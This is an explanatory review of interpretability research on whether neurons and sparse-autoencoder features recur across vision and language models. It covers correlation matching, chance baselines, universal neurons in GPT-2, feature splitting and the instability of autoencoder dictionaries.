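| Layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 (%) | Prediction error, λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 37 | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 63 | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
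| 4 | 92 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 75 | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In the first two layers, the prediction is almost as accurate when it has to rely on a few neurons. With a slightly stronger penalty in the first layer, it used an average of 4.7 neurons for each neuron it predicted, and the error rose to 0.235. In the second layer, it used only 2.5 neurons on average, but the error was much higher, so the smaller number doesn't mean that the second layer matched better.

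The last column gives a baseline for the errors. The strongest penalty presumably pushes nearly all the weights to zero, so an error of about 0.5 means almost no prediction. Without a penalty, the prediction was only slightly better than this in the fourth layer and no better in the fifth. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the deeper layers really differ or the fitting had failed, so they drew no strong conclusions about them. They also compared each layer only with the same layer in the other network, so they would have missed a feature that one network computes a layer later.

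Next, they grouped neurons from both networks. In one version, they repeatedly merged neurons, and later groups, with the largest prediction weights between them. Most of the smallest groups in the first layer contained one neuron from each network, while some larger ones contained four from each. In another version, they linked neurons whose correlation exceeded a threshold and looked for densely connected groups. In the second layer, four neurons in one network and three in the other formed a group that responded to green objects.

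They concluded that some neurons have individual counterparts in the other network. Others belong to small groups that span similar subspaces in both networks, but the individual neurons differ, so each network has its own axes for the shared subspace. A third set seemed specific to one network. The groups support the claim that features are universal, but weaken the case for universal neurons.

These results come from about the easiest case for finding agreement, since all four networks had the same architecture and learned from the same photographs. Li and colleagues also did not report what correlations to expect by chance. This matters because Brown and colleagues found that networks with random weights can match even better than trained ones.

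### Rosetta Neurons

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for matches between much more varied networks. Five of their models take images as input. One learned from class labels, three learned without labels, and one was CLIP, which learned from images and captions. The other three were the GANs BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL. For each GAN, the method works as follows:

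1. Generate 1,600 images and record the activation map of every channel in the GAN.
2. Feed the images to another model, record its maps and resize them to match.
3. Correlate every channel in the GAN with every channel in the other model, over all images and positions and across all layers.
4. Keep a pair only if each channel is among the other's five best matches.
5. Repeat this for the other models and keep the GAN channels that have a partner in all of them.
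6. Group GAN channels that match each other, since several can represent the same thing.

Comparing all layers removes one limitation of the 2015 study. About 50 groups typically remained for a given set of models and images. Some corresponded to objects or parts, such as a person's head, a hand or a fish, and others to contours, shading or skin tone. Fifty is few for networks with thousands of channels, but requiring a partner in every model is strict, and the count doesn't measure how much any two of the models share.

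These models were trained on different tasks, which makes their agreement more impressive than the agreement among Li and colleagues' networks. But most of them learned from ImageNet, except for CLIP, which was trained on images from the web, and the StyleGAN2 models, which were trained on images of cats or horses. The shared neurons therefore can't come only from one task or architecture, but overlapping training images could explain many of them.

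### What the edits test

Researchers can also use the GAN to see what a matched neuron represents. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues recorded the neurons' activation maps on a chosen picture, then searched for a latent vector z that produced the same maps in the matching GAN channels. When they did this for one pair at a time, they found that a neuron that seemed to detect hats actually responded to the colour red.

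To edit a picture, they changed the target maps and searched for z again. Shifting or enlarging all the matched maps did the same to the object in the picture. Setting one or two maps to their minimum value removed the beer from a glass or the food from a plate, and raising one added a tongue to a dog.

These edits are weaker causal evidence than switching a unit off. The search changes z, which affects every channel in the GAN, so the result shows that pictures with a low activation in the "beer" channel tend not to contain beer, but not that this channel produces the beer. The edits were made through z because setting the channels directly produced visible flaws in large GANs.

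They also used the matches to reconstruct photographs. They took a standard method for finding a latent vector that reproduces a given photograph and added a term that rewards agreement between matched channels. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a pixel-based measure of similarity, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. The matched channels therefore carry useful information about an image's layout. A comparison with randomly paired channels would show how much of the gain depends on the matching.

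One of their examples illustrates Olah and colleagues' worry about correlated features. A channel in StyleGAN-XL and the matching channel in one of the self-supervised models seemed to detect dogs' tongues. In a picture of a dog whose tongue wasn't visible, both were active where the tongue would have been. Both channels may therefore be responding to the surroundings of a tongue rather than the tongue itself.

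### Chance baselines and larger models

The two neurons with the highest correlation in the whole table are always each other's best match, even if that correlation is low, so a count of mutual best matches also needs a chance baseline. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured this baseline by running the procedure on untrained networks and by shuffling the positions in one trained network's activations. After shuffling, each neuron kept its usual range of values but no longer responded to the same input as its partner. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the shuffled activations produced only about 20 to 100, with no systematic increase in larger models.

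This doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues, who measured the correlation between matched neurons, not the number of mutual matches. The 2026 study also compares different architectures, so shared architecture is less likely to produce matches between its untrained networks.

The new study's vision experiments matched neurons in image generators with neurons in models that take images as input. The models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The generators were diffusion models that produce an image in one step. The 2023 method had failed on diffusion models, possibly because the noisy image entering each step influences the result more than any single unit does. The new study ran the models on 50,000 generated images and kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match.

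The number of matches R grew with the average number of neurons x in the two models as

R = c xᵅ

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, a factor of 15. With α = 0.6, the number of shared neurons would grow by a factor of 15^0.6, or about 5, so their share of all neurons would fall to about a third of its starting value. Larger models thus have more shared neurons, but an even larger number without a match.

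The fitted curves explain around 99% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, but each vision curve is based on only three to five model sizes. The largest generators come from different families than the smaller ones, so a change in training method could be mistaken for an effect of size. Dravid and colleagues also list DINOv3, a newer self-supervised model, as a failure case.

Their explanation is that features compete for clean neurons. They rank features by importance, assume that the importance of feature r is proportional to r^(−β) with β above 1, and define isolation as the ratio of a feature's variance in its best neuron to the variance from everything else. Under a limited total budget, the best isolation for feature r is

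s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cut-off r₀, and zero beyond it. A feature recurs as a matched neuron if s(r) exceeds some threshold.

For example, with β = 2 and r₀ = 100, the tenth feature has an isolation of 99, the fiftieth has 3 and the hundredth has 0. Fifty neurons recur if the threshold is 3. The total isolation needed grows roughly with r₀², so doubling the number of recurring neurons takes about four times as many total neurons. In general, the number of recurring neurons grows as x^(1/β), and the measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The remaining features share neurons, in mixtures that can differ between networks.

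If this account is right, recurring neurons should also respond to fewer unrelated things as models grow. To test this in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, Dravid and colleagues showed a vision-language model the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size among recurring neurons and fell among the others. The trend fits the prediction, but the test relies on top-activating images, and such images could have made neuron 379 look like a clock detector.

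## Neurons that recur across language models

Single units in language models can also track recognisable properties. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text, which is usually one character. They then fitted a linear sentiment classifier to the network's 4,096 units, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and found that the classifier relied mostly on one unit. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all the units.

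Fixing the unit's value at 1 while the network generated text produced positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced negative ones. The negative reviews sometimes included praise, perhaps because the training data contained over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced this work, claims that the unit contains "almost all of the sentiment signal". The two percentages show that the unit is enough to detect sentiment, but the other units might carry the same information. Testing this would require fitting a new classifier to only the other units.

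The result comes from one network, so it also doesn't show that other models have a sentiment neuron. Radford and colleagues said that why sentiment ended up in a single unit was an open question. They suggested that sentiment is especially useful for predicting reviews, and that the elementwise operations in this type of network may favour individual units. Sentiment might be less useful for predicting other text, and a second model trained on the same reviews might spread it over several units.

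### Five GPT-2 models with different random seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested for recurrence directly. They took five GPT-2 Medium models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights, and compared every neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four. The neurons are those of the feedforward blocks. Each one computes

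a = σ(w_in · x + b)

from the residual stream x, where σ is a smooth version of the ReLU, and then adds a × w_out to the stream. The nonlinearity gives these neurons a privileged basis.

They measured the correlation between two neurons' activations over 100 million tokens of varied text. With nearly 100,000 candidates in each model, they needed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation, and searched the result for the best match again. The excess correlation of neuron i is

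ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ [maxⱼ ρₘ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄ₘ(i, j)]

where M is the set of the other models, ρₘ(i, j) is the correlation with neuron j of model m, and ρ̄ₘ(i, j) is the correlation with coordinate j after the rotation.

For example, a neuron might have these correlations with its best matches:

| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
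| After rotation | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Its excess correlation is 0.79 − 0.24 = 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this one is universal. A neuron with averages of 0.85 and 0.45 has better matches, but its excess correlation is only 0.40 because random mixtures of neurons also correlate with it fairly well. The measure therefore tests whether models share individual neurons, not just whether they share information.

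Only 1,253 of the first model's 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. These conditions make matches easier to find, so one would expect even fewer between models with different architectures or training data.

Whether a neuron had a counterpart depended little on which other model it was compared with. On average, a neuron's best match in the most similar model had a correlation only 0.049 higher than its best match in the least similar one. For universal neurons, the gap was 0.105. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths in their networks.

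Universal neurons usually had larger weights than other neurons and were active less often. Their values before the nonlinearity were mostly negative, with occasional large positive values, as expected of neurons that detect something rare. The values of other neurons typically followed a bell curve.

### Words, letters, positions and topics

To find out what universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues first inspected many of them by hand. They then wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token as having some property or not, such as containing a digit. A test's score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that the label removes:

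1 − [(1 − β) σ₀² + β σ₁²] / σ²

Here β is the fraction of tokens with the property, σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the neuron's activation on tokens with and without it, and σ² is the variance over all tokens. Suppose a tenth of the tokens have the property. The neuron's activation averages 5 on those tokens, with a variance of 1, and 0 on the others, with a variance of 0.1. The total variance is then 2.44, of which 0.19 is within the two groups, so the property explains 92% of the variance.

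They sorted the neurons into several families:

- **Unigram neurons**, the most common type, respond to one particular word or part of a word. They occur mostly in the first two layers.
- **Alphabet neurons** respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. There were universal ones for 18 of the 26 letters.
- **Previous-token neurons** respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma.
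- **Position neurons** depend on how far into the text the token is.
- **Syntax neurons** respond to properties such as negation, plurals or verb forms, and occur throughout the network.
- **Semantic neurons** respond to topics or contexts, such as medical text, languages other than English, or places in Canada.

Many of these properties are simple facts about a token that are already in the model's input. Unigram and position neurons repeat information that the embeddings alone could supply. But topics are harder to label automatically, so the tests probably missed many semantic neurons.

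### Neurons with the same effect on the output

Neurons in two models can also affect the output in similar ways without responding to the same inputs. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores gives the neuron's approximate direct effect on the score of every token. Gurnee and colleagues found prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, most of which are probably years. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, and partition neurons raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest. One partition neuron raised the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowered the scores of those that don't.

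In all five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. This pattern in the weights can recur without every prediction neuron having a counterpart in the other models. Suppression neurons were more active when the next token was one of those they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think they fire when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and that combining several neurons with independent errors gives a better estimate.

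They tested two further roles by intervention. The first is that of **entropy neurons**, which change how confident the prediction is. One neuron in the last layer had large output weights but almost no direct effect on the tokens' relative scores. Before computing those scores, the model divides the stream by its standard deviation, a step called layer normalisation. A neuron that lengthens the stream without favouring any token therefore shrinks the differences between all scores. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 88%. Halving both scores reduces this to 73%, but the first still ranks higher.

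When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this entropy neuron at increasing values, the standard deviation rose sharply and the predictions became less certain, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. They compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Another neuron, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886), made predictions more certain. They found a similar pair in one GPT-2 Small model. The entropy neuron may not be a general control for confidence, though, because they forced the neurons to fixed values, and in some cases raising the entropy neuron made predictions more certain.

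**Attention deactivation neurons** can switch off an attention head, the part of an attention block that copies information from other positions. A head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the earlier tokens. In a typical head, attending to the marker at the start of the text contributes almost nothing to the output. If the marker gets 0.9 of the weight, only 0.1 is left for everything else and the head has little effect. When Gurnee and colleagues removed one neuron's contribution to the input of a head in the next layer, the head put less weight on the marker and its output grew. They give five more examples.

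These interventions confirm what particular neurons do in particular models. The evidence that a role recurs across seeds is strongest for prediction and suppression neurons, whose distribution across layers was compared in all five models.

### When universal neurons appear in training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. They measured the same kind of excess correlation over 5 million tokens, but applied the threshold to each pair of models separately instead of averaging over the other four models. The table gives the percentage of neurons that were universal at each of three thresholds.

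| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Most of the final number of universal neurons was already present at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. Finding out when these neurons first appear would require earlier checkpoints. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers near the middle. Some persistence is expected because both models continue training from the weights they already have.

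Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero. This substantially raised the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and changed the predicted probabilities a lot. Removing universal neurons from the first layer did by far the most damage, probably because this layer contains many unigram neurons and all later layers depend on what it adds to the stream.

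As a control, they removed all the non-universal neurons, and the predictions changed little. They describe no control group with the same number of neurons or the same activity. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights, so removing them could do more damage even if recurrence were unrelated to importance. A fairer control would be to remove non-universal neurons that are in the same layers and usually contribute as much to the residual stream.

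The result for the control group is also puzzling because, taken literally, it means that removing about 94% of the feedforward neurons barely affected the model. Merullo and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing feedforward blocks from BLOOM greatly reduced its accuracy on a task that required more than copying. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the experiment is good evidence that universal neurons matter, but not that they matter more than comparable neurons.

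### Why so few neurons match

The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary and has a large effect on the count. In the 2025 study, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 raised the share of universal neurons from 2.41% to 11.33%. Even at 0.4, nearly nine out of ten neurons failed, so a strict threshold doesn't fully explain why most neurons don't match.

Gurnee and colleagues found many universal neurons that seemed to duplicate each other, including 105 for the marker at the start of the text. Exact duplicates can't lower the count of universal neurons, because the method can match several neurons in one model to the same neuron in another.

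However, noisy copies can lower it. Suppose a neuron in each model tracks the same feature, but each adds an independent error with the same variance as the feature. Their correlation is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the neurons fail once the baseline is subtracted. If each model has four such neurons, averaging each model's four cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The models would then share the feature reliably without having a universal neuron for it.

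Superposition is another possible explanation, because two models may mix features differently in their neurons. For example, a neuron in one model might respond to features 1 and 2, and a neuron in the other to features 1 and 3. If the features are independent and equally variable, the neurons' correlation is again 0.5, even though both models have feature 1.

The bell curves of non-universal neurons fit this explanation, because a sum of many independent features tends towards a bell curve. The curves are evidence that these neurons mix features, but they would also appear if the features merely lay at an angle to the neurons. Neither GPT-2 study included a count of the features in a layer, so the results can't distinguish the two cases. Gurnee and colleagues proposed repeating the comparison with features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

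The models may also really differ. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in random seed. During training, the predictions first became more similar and then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the", than for rare tokens and content words.

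This fits the many universal neurons for individual words, and it suggests that some neurons have no match in the other model because that model hasn't learned the same thing. But differences in output can't explain every failure to match, because two models could make identical predictions while distributing the computation differently across their neurons.

Mixing is probably the main reason, since it accounts for both the low correlations and the bell curves. Correlations between single neurons aren't enough to determine how much of the mixing comes from superposition, or how many features are truly missing from the other model.

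### Neurons shared between languages in one model

Neurons can also recur across languages within a single model. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) tested whether BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, uses the same neurons for a meaning such as "earthquake" in Spanish and in Chinese. They took 200 word meanings and collected English Wikipedia sentences with and without each one. They then used a translation model to translate the sentences into the other languages.

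They scored every feedforward neuron by how well its activation separated sentences that contained a concept from those that didn't, and kept the 500 best neurons for each concept and language. By the end of training, any two languages shared roughly 83 of these 500. Two random sets of 500 from the model's roughly 100,000 feedforward neurons would share only two or three.

The overlap grew during training and was largest in the middle layers. In the early layers, many neurons identified a concept in one language, probably by recognising parts of words, but few of them identified it in other languages. Languages with the same script tended to share more neurons. Shared spelling can't fully explain this, because Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam also had similar neurons despite their different scripts.

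To test whether the neurons affect the output, Riemenschneider and Frank set the 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values for that concept and let the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the earthquake neurons found with Spanish text produced Spanish text about earthquakes. After 400,000 steps, they still produced text about earthquakes, but mostly in English, probably because English was the most common language in the training data. Neurons found with Swahili text never made the model write Swahili.

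This is a different kind of recurrence from the one in the GPT-2 studies. BLOOM uses the same weights for all its languages, and a model with limited capacity can save space by using one neuron for a concept in several languages. A second BLOOM trained from another seed might also share neurons between Spanish and Chinese, but they could be different neurons from the first model's.

A high overlap between two models can likewise come from a common origin. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compares a mathematical and a vision-language version of Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion parameters. It reports that they shared 4,703 (74.5%) of the 6,312 neurons that were active in either model on inference tasks. But both versions appear to have started from the same language model, so they may have inherited most of this overlap. Many of the shared "neurons" are also in attention layers,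 unlike those in the GPT-2 comparisons.

### Models larger than GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues checked their weight patterns in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Prediction neurons again became common in the second half of the network, with suppression neurons near the end. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, reports that entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 act through the final layer normalisation. *Neurons in Large Language Models*, by Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, reports detectors for particular tokens and short word sequences in the OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Riemenschneider and Frank saw the same trends in a BLOOM model with 7 billion parameters.

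These results show that types of neuron recur in larger models, but not that each neuron has a partner in another model. Gurnee and colleagues say they used small models because matching neurons across seeds requires training several separate copies of the same model. In their 2026 study of scale, Dravid and colleagues avoid the need for such copies by applying their rule of mutual best matches to independently trained language models, as well as vision models. They give examples of matched neurons that fire on the same passages.

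In the vision experiments, larger models had more shared neurons, but these made up a smaller share of all neurons. From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, both figures fell, the share from 4.16% to about 1.3% and the number from about 1,530 to 1,253. Size may not be the cause, since Pythia-160M has as many feedforward neurons as GPT-2 Small but less than a third as many universal ones.

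## Whether learned features and whole representations recur

Two language models can share a feature without having matching neurons for it, because the neurons in each model may combine that feature with different others. To try to get around this, researchers either train a sparse autoencoder on each model to separate the features before matching them, or compare how the models arrange a whole set of inputs rather than matching individual features.

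### Training a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of a larger one as sums of a few directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained one on the feedforward neurons of a small language model. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the strength of each feature,

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

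and the decoder rebuilds the vector from directions dᵢ of length 1:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The wᵢ are learned weights, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. Training minimises the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The directions dᵢ form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the activation space has dimensions.

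Suppose a dictionary for a plane contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and b is zero. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, which gives a penalty of 2λ. It is also about 1.41 times the third direction, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training favours using the third direction alone. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

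The loss has no term for meaning, and the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded more strongly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes readable text. This effect, which they call feature splitting, complicates any comparison because two dictionaries can divide the same inputs among their features differently.

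### Matching features between two small transformers

Researchers can use cosine similarity to compare feature directions from two dictionaries trained on the same layer. This doesn't work between models, because their activation spaces have unrelated axes and often different numbers of dimensions. Instead, researchers correlate how strongly the features activate on the same text, as they do with neurons.

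Bricken and colleagues compared learned features in two transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Each transformer had one layer with 512 feedforward neurons, and the researchers learned a separate dictionary of 4,096 features for each. The median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The comparison slightly favours features, since each had eight times as many possible matches, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

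Features that fire on the same text may still have different effects. The two models' features for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their direct effects on the scores of possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two features for the name of a scientific journal had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated. Both strongly raised the score of the full stop that comes next, but their effects on all other tokens were mostly noise.

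Bricken and colleagues also multiplied each feature's strength by its effect on the token that came next, to give more weight to effects that matter. Features that fired together usually matched on this measure too, so the evidence covers what the features do as well as when they fire. However, it comes from only two tiny models with the same architecture and training data. They call this the most minimal version of universality.

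### Features in larger language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models of different sizes, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked whether features that correspond also have similar relations to each other, for example whether "angry" lies close to "sad" in both dictionaries. They worked in three steps:

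1. Pair each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose strength correlates with it most.
2. Discard pairs that mainly fire on things like punctuation or spaces, pairs with no common word among their five top tokens, and pairs in which several features share a partner.
3. Compare the arrangement of the remaining directions in the two models.

One of their measures, SVCCA, reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the combinations of those dimensions that correlate most between the two sets, and averages the correlations. The score for layer 11 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 21 of the larger one was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings.

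The second step removed most of the features, typically leaving about 20% of the pairs. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that discarding pairs raised the scores considerably. They found that a matching subset exists, which is compatible with large differences between the dictionaries.

True pairs could score higher than random ones merely because both models place emotions in one region and countries in another. To check this, Lan and colleagues also shuffled pairs within a single topic, much as Fournier and colleagues had shuffled word pairs within a relation. For 24 emotion features in two Pythia models, the score was 0.83 for the true pairs and 0.15 after shuffling. For countries in two Gemma models, the scores were 0.39 and 0.17, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for most topics, so a shared division into topics does not fully explain the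 similarity between models.

### Same activations, different features

The studies by Bricken and Lan changed both the model and the autoencoder, so a feature without a match may be absent from the second model, or the second autoencoder may have failed to find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model fixed to isolate the autoencoder's contribution in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both trained on the same activations in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

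They found the best one-to-one pairing of the features, as Li and colleagues had done for neurons, once from the decoder directions dᵢ and once from the encoder weights wᵢ. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 features for the much larger Llama 3 8B.

Chance can't explain the matches, since random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7. But if only 42% of features match between two dictionaries for the same model, a 42% match between two models isn't evidence that the models differ.

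Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in another dictionary mostly responded to punctuation. A single dictionary can therefore omit a feature that the model has.

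Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered the overlap between dictionaries, while longer training raised it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, like those of Bricken and colleagues, agreed more than TopK autoencoders did.

How many features count as recurring also depends on the definition of a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) separately reports the average best cosine, the fraction of features with a best cosine above 0.7, and the fraction that meet Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. If a feature and its counterpart had a cosine of 0.8 between their decoder directions but only 0.5 between their encoder weights, the feature would pass the 0.7 rule but fail the stricter one.

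Lan and colleagues ran a similar control. Autoencoders trained from different seeds on the same layers of Pythia-70M had an average SVCCA score of 0.376, well below the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. The Pythia autoencoders had been trained on only 100 million tokens, about 1% as many as a public set of autoencoders for the same model. For a one-layer model of children's stories, two seeds gave a score of 0.94. The quality of the autoencoders can therefore affect the score more than a change of model does.

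### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For every feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the others. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

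They repeated the experiment with other types of autoencoder, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Autoencoder | Active features per input | Explained variance (%) | Stable features (%) | Unstable features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
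| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2 | 60.2 | 3.8 |

The model is the same in every row, so all the differences come from the autoencoders. The L1 autoencoders are the most stable but reconstruct the activations least accurately. TopK and JumpReLU, in the last two rows, have the same explained variance, but TopK has three times as many unstable features. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

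Unstable features fired less often than stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. Removing them also harmed the model's predictions much less, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate for their firing less often.

A feature can fail to reappear even if both autoencoders have found the same subspace. Suppose one dictionary describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another describes it with (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). The directions within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same space, but no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. With a matching threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries would have no matching features.

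Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this often happens in practice. The space spanned by the unstable features of one run closely approximated that of another, though each space has an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap would occur by chance. They also tested the mechanism more directly by generating artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a common plane. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. This shows that a crowded subspace is enough to produce unstable features, though not that it produces all of them in GPT-2.

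Replacing GPT-2's weights with random ones sharply reduced the share of stable features. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so a high-scoring description isn't evidence that a feature will recur. Lan and colleagues also found very little similarity between dictionaries for a trained Pythia model and a Pythia model with random weights. The features that recur therefore reflect something the model has learned, not just the statistics of the text that both autoencoders saw.

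Shared starting weights can make dictionaries look more stable than they are. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that the stability claimed for archetypal autoencoders came from initialising the runs identically. The paper's method ties the encoder more closely to the decoder, which made dictionaries from different seeds more alike for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection in which every autoencoder started from the same seed. Lan and colleagues used this collection to compare two Gemma-2 models, but the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so the shared seed should matter less there.

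### One dictionary for several models

Another option is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models: DinoV2, which learned without labels, SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, and a classifier called ViT. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of 6,144 features, here called concepts. At each training step, one model's activations determine the strengths Z of the concepts, and the decoders D⁽ʲ⁾ then try to rebuild the activations A⁽ʲ⁾ of every model from Z. The loss is

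|A⁽¹⁾ − ZD⁽¹⁾| + |A⁽²⁾ − ZD⁽²⁾| + |A⁽³⁾ − ZD⁽³⁾|

Concept 500 has a direction in each model from the start, so no matching is needed afterwards. More than 1,000 concepts fired about equally often in all three models. Concepts can fire equally often on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a concept that fired in one model fired in all three on the same image patch. The average was 27% for DinoV2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT, and it was between 50% and 80% for roughly the 100 most important concepts.

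The loss favours shared concepts, so these numbers are a biased estimate of how much the models share. A concept that reduces the error by 2 in each of the three models lowers the total by 6. One that reduces the error by 3 in DinoV2 alone lowers the total by 3, and only in steps where DinoV2 supplies the strengths. Because the dictionary has limited room, training will tend to keep the shared concept. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Some concepts still fired only in DinoV2, including several for converging perspective lines and tilted views.

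Joint training could also give related but different features the same number. Thasarathan and colleagues generated the images that most activated a "brown grass" concept, and the images for some of the models included birds. The models may therefore have different features for things that often appear together in photographs.

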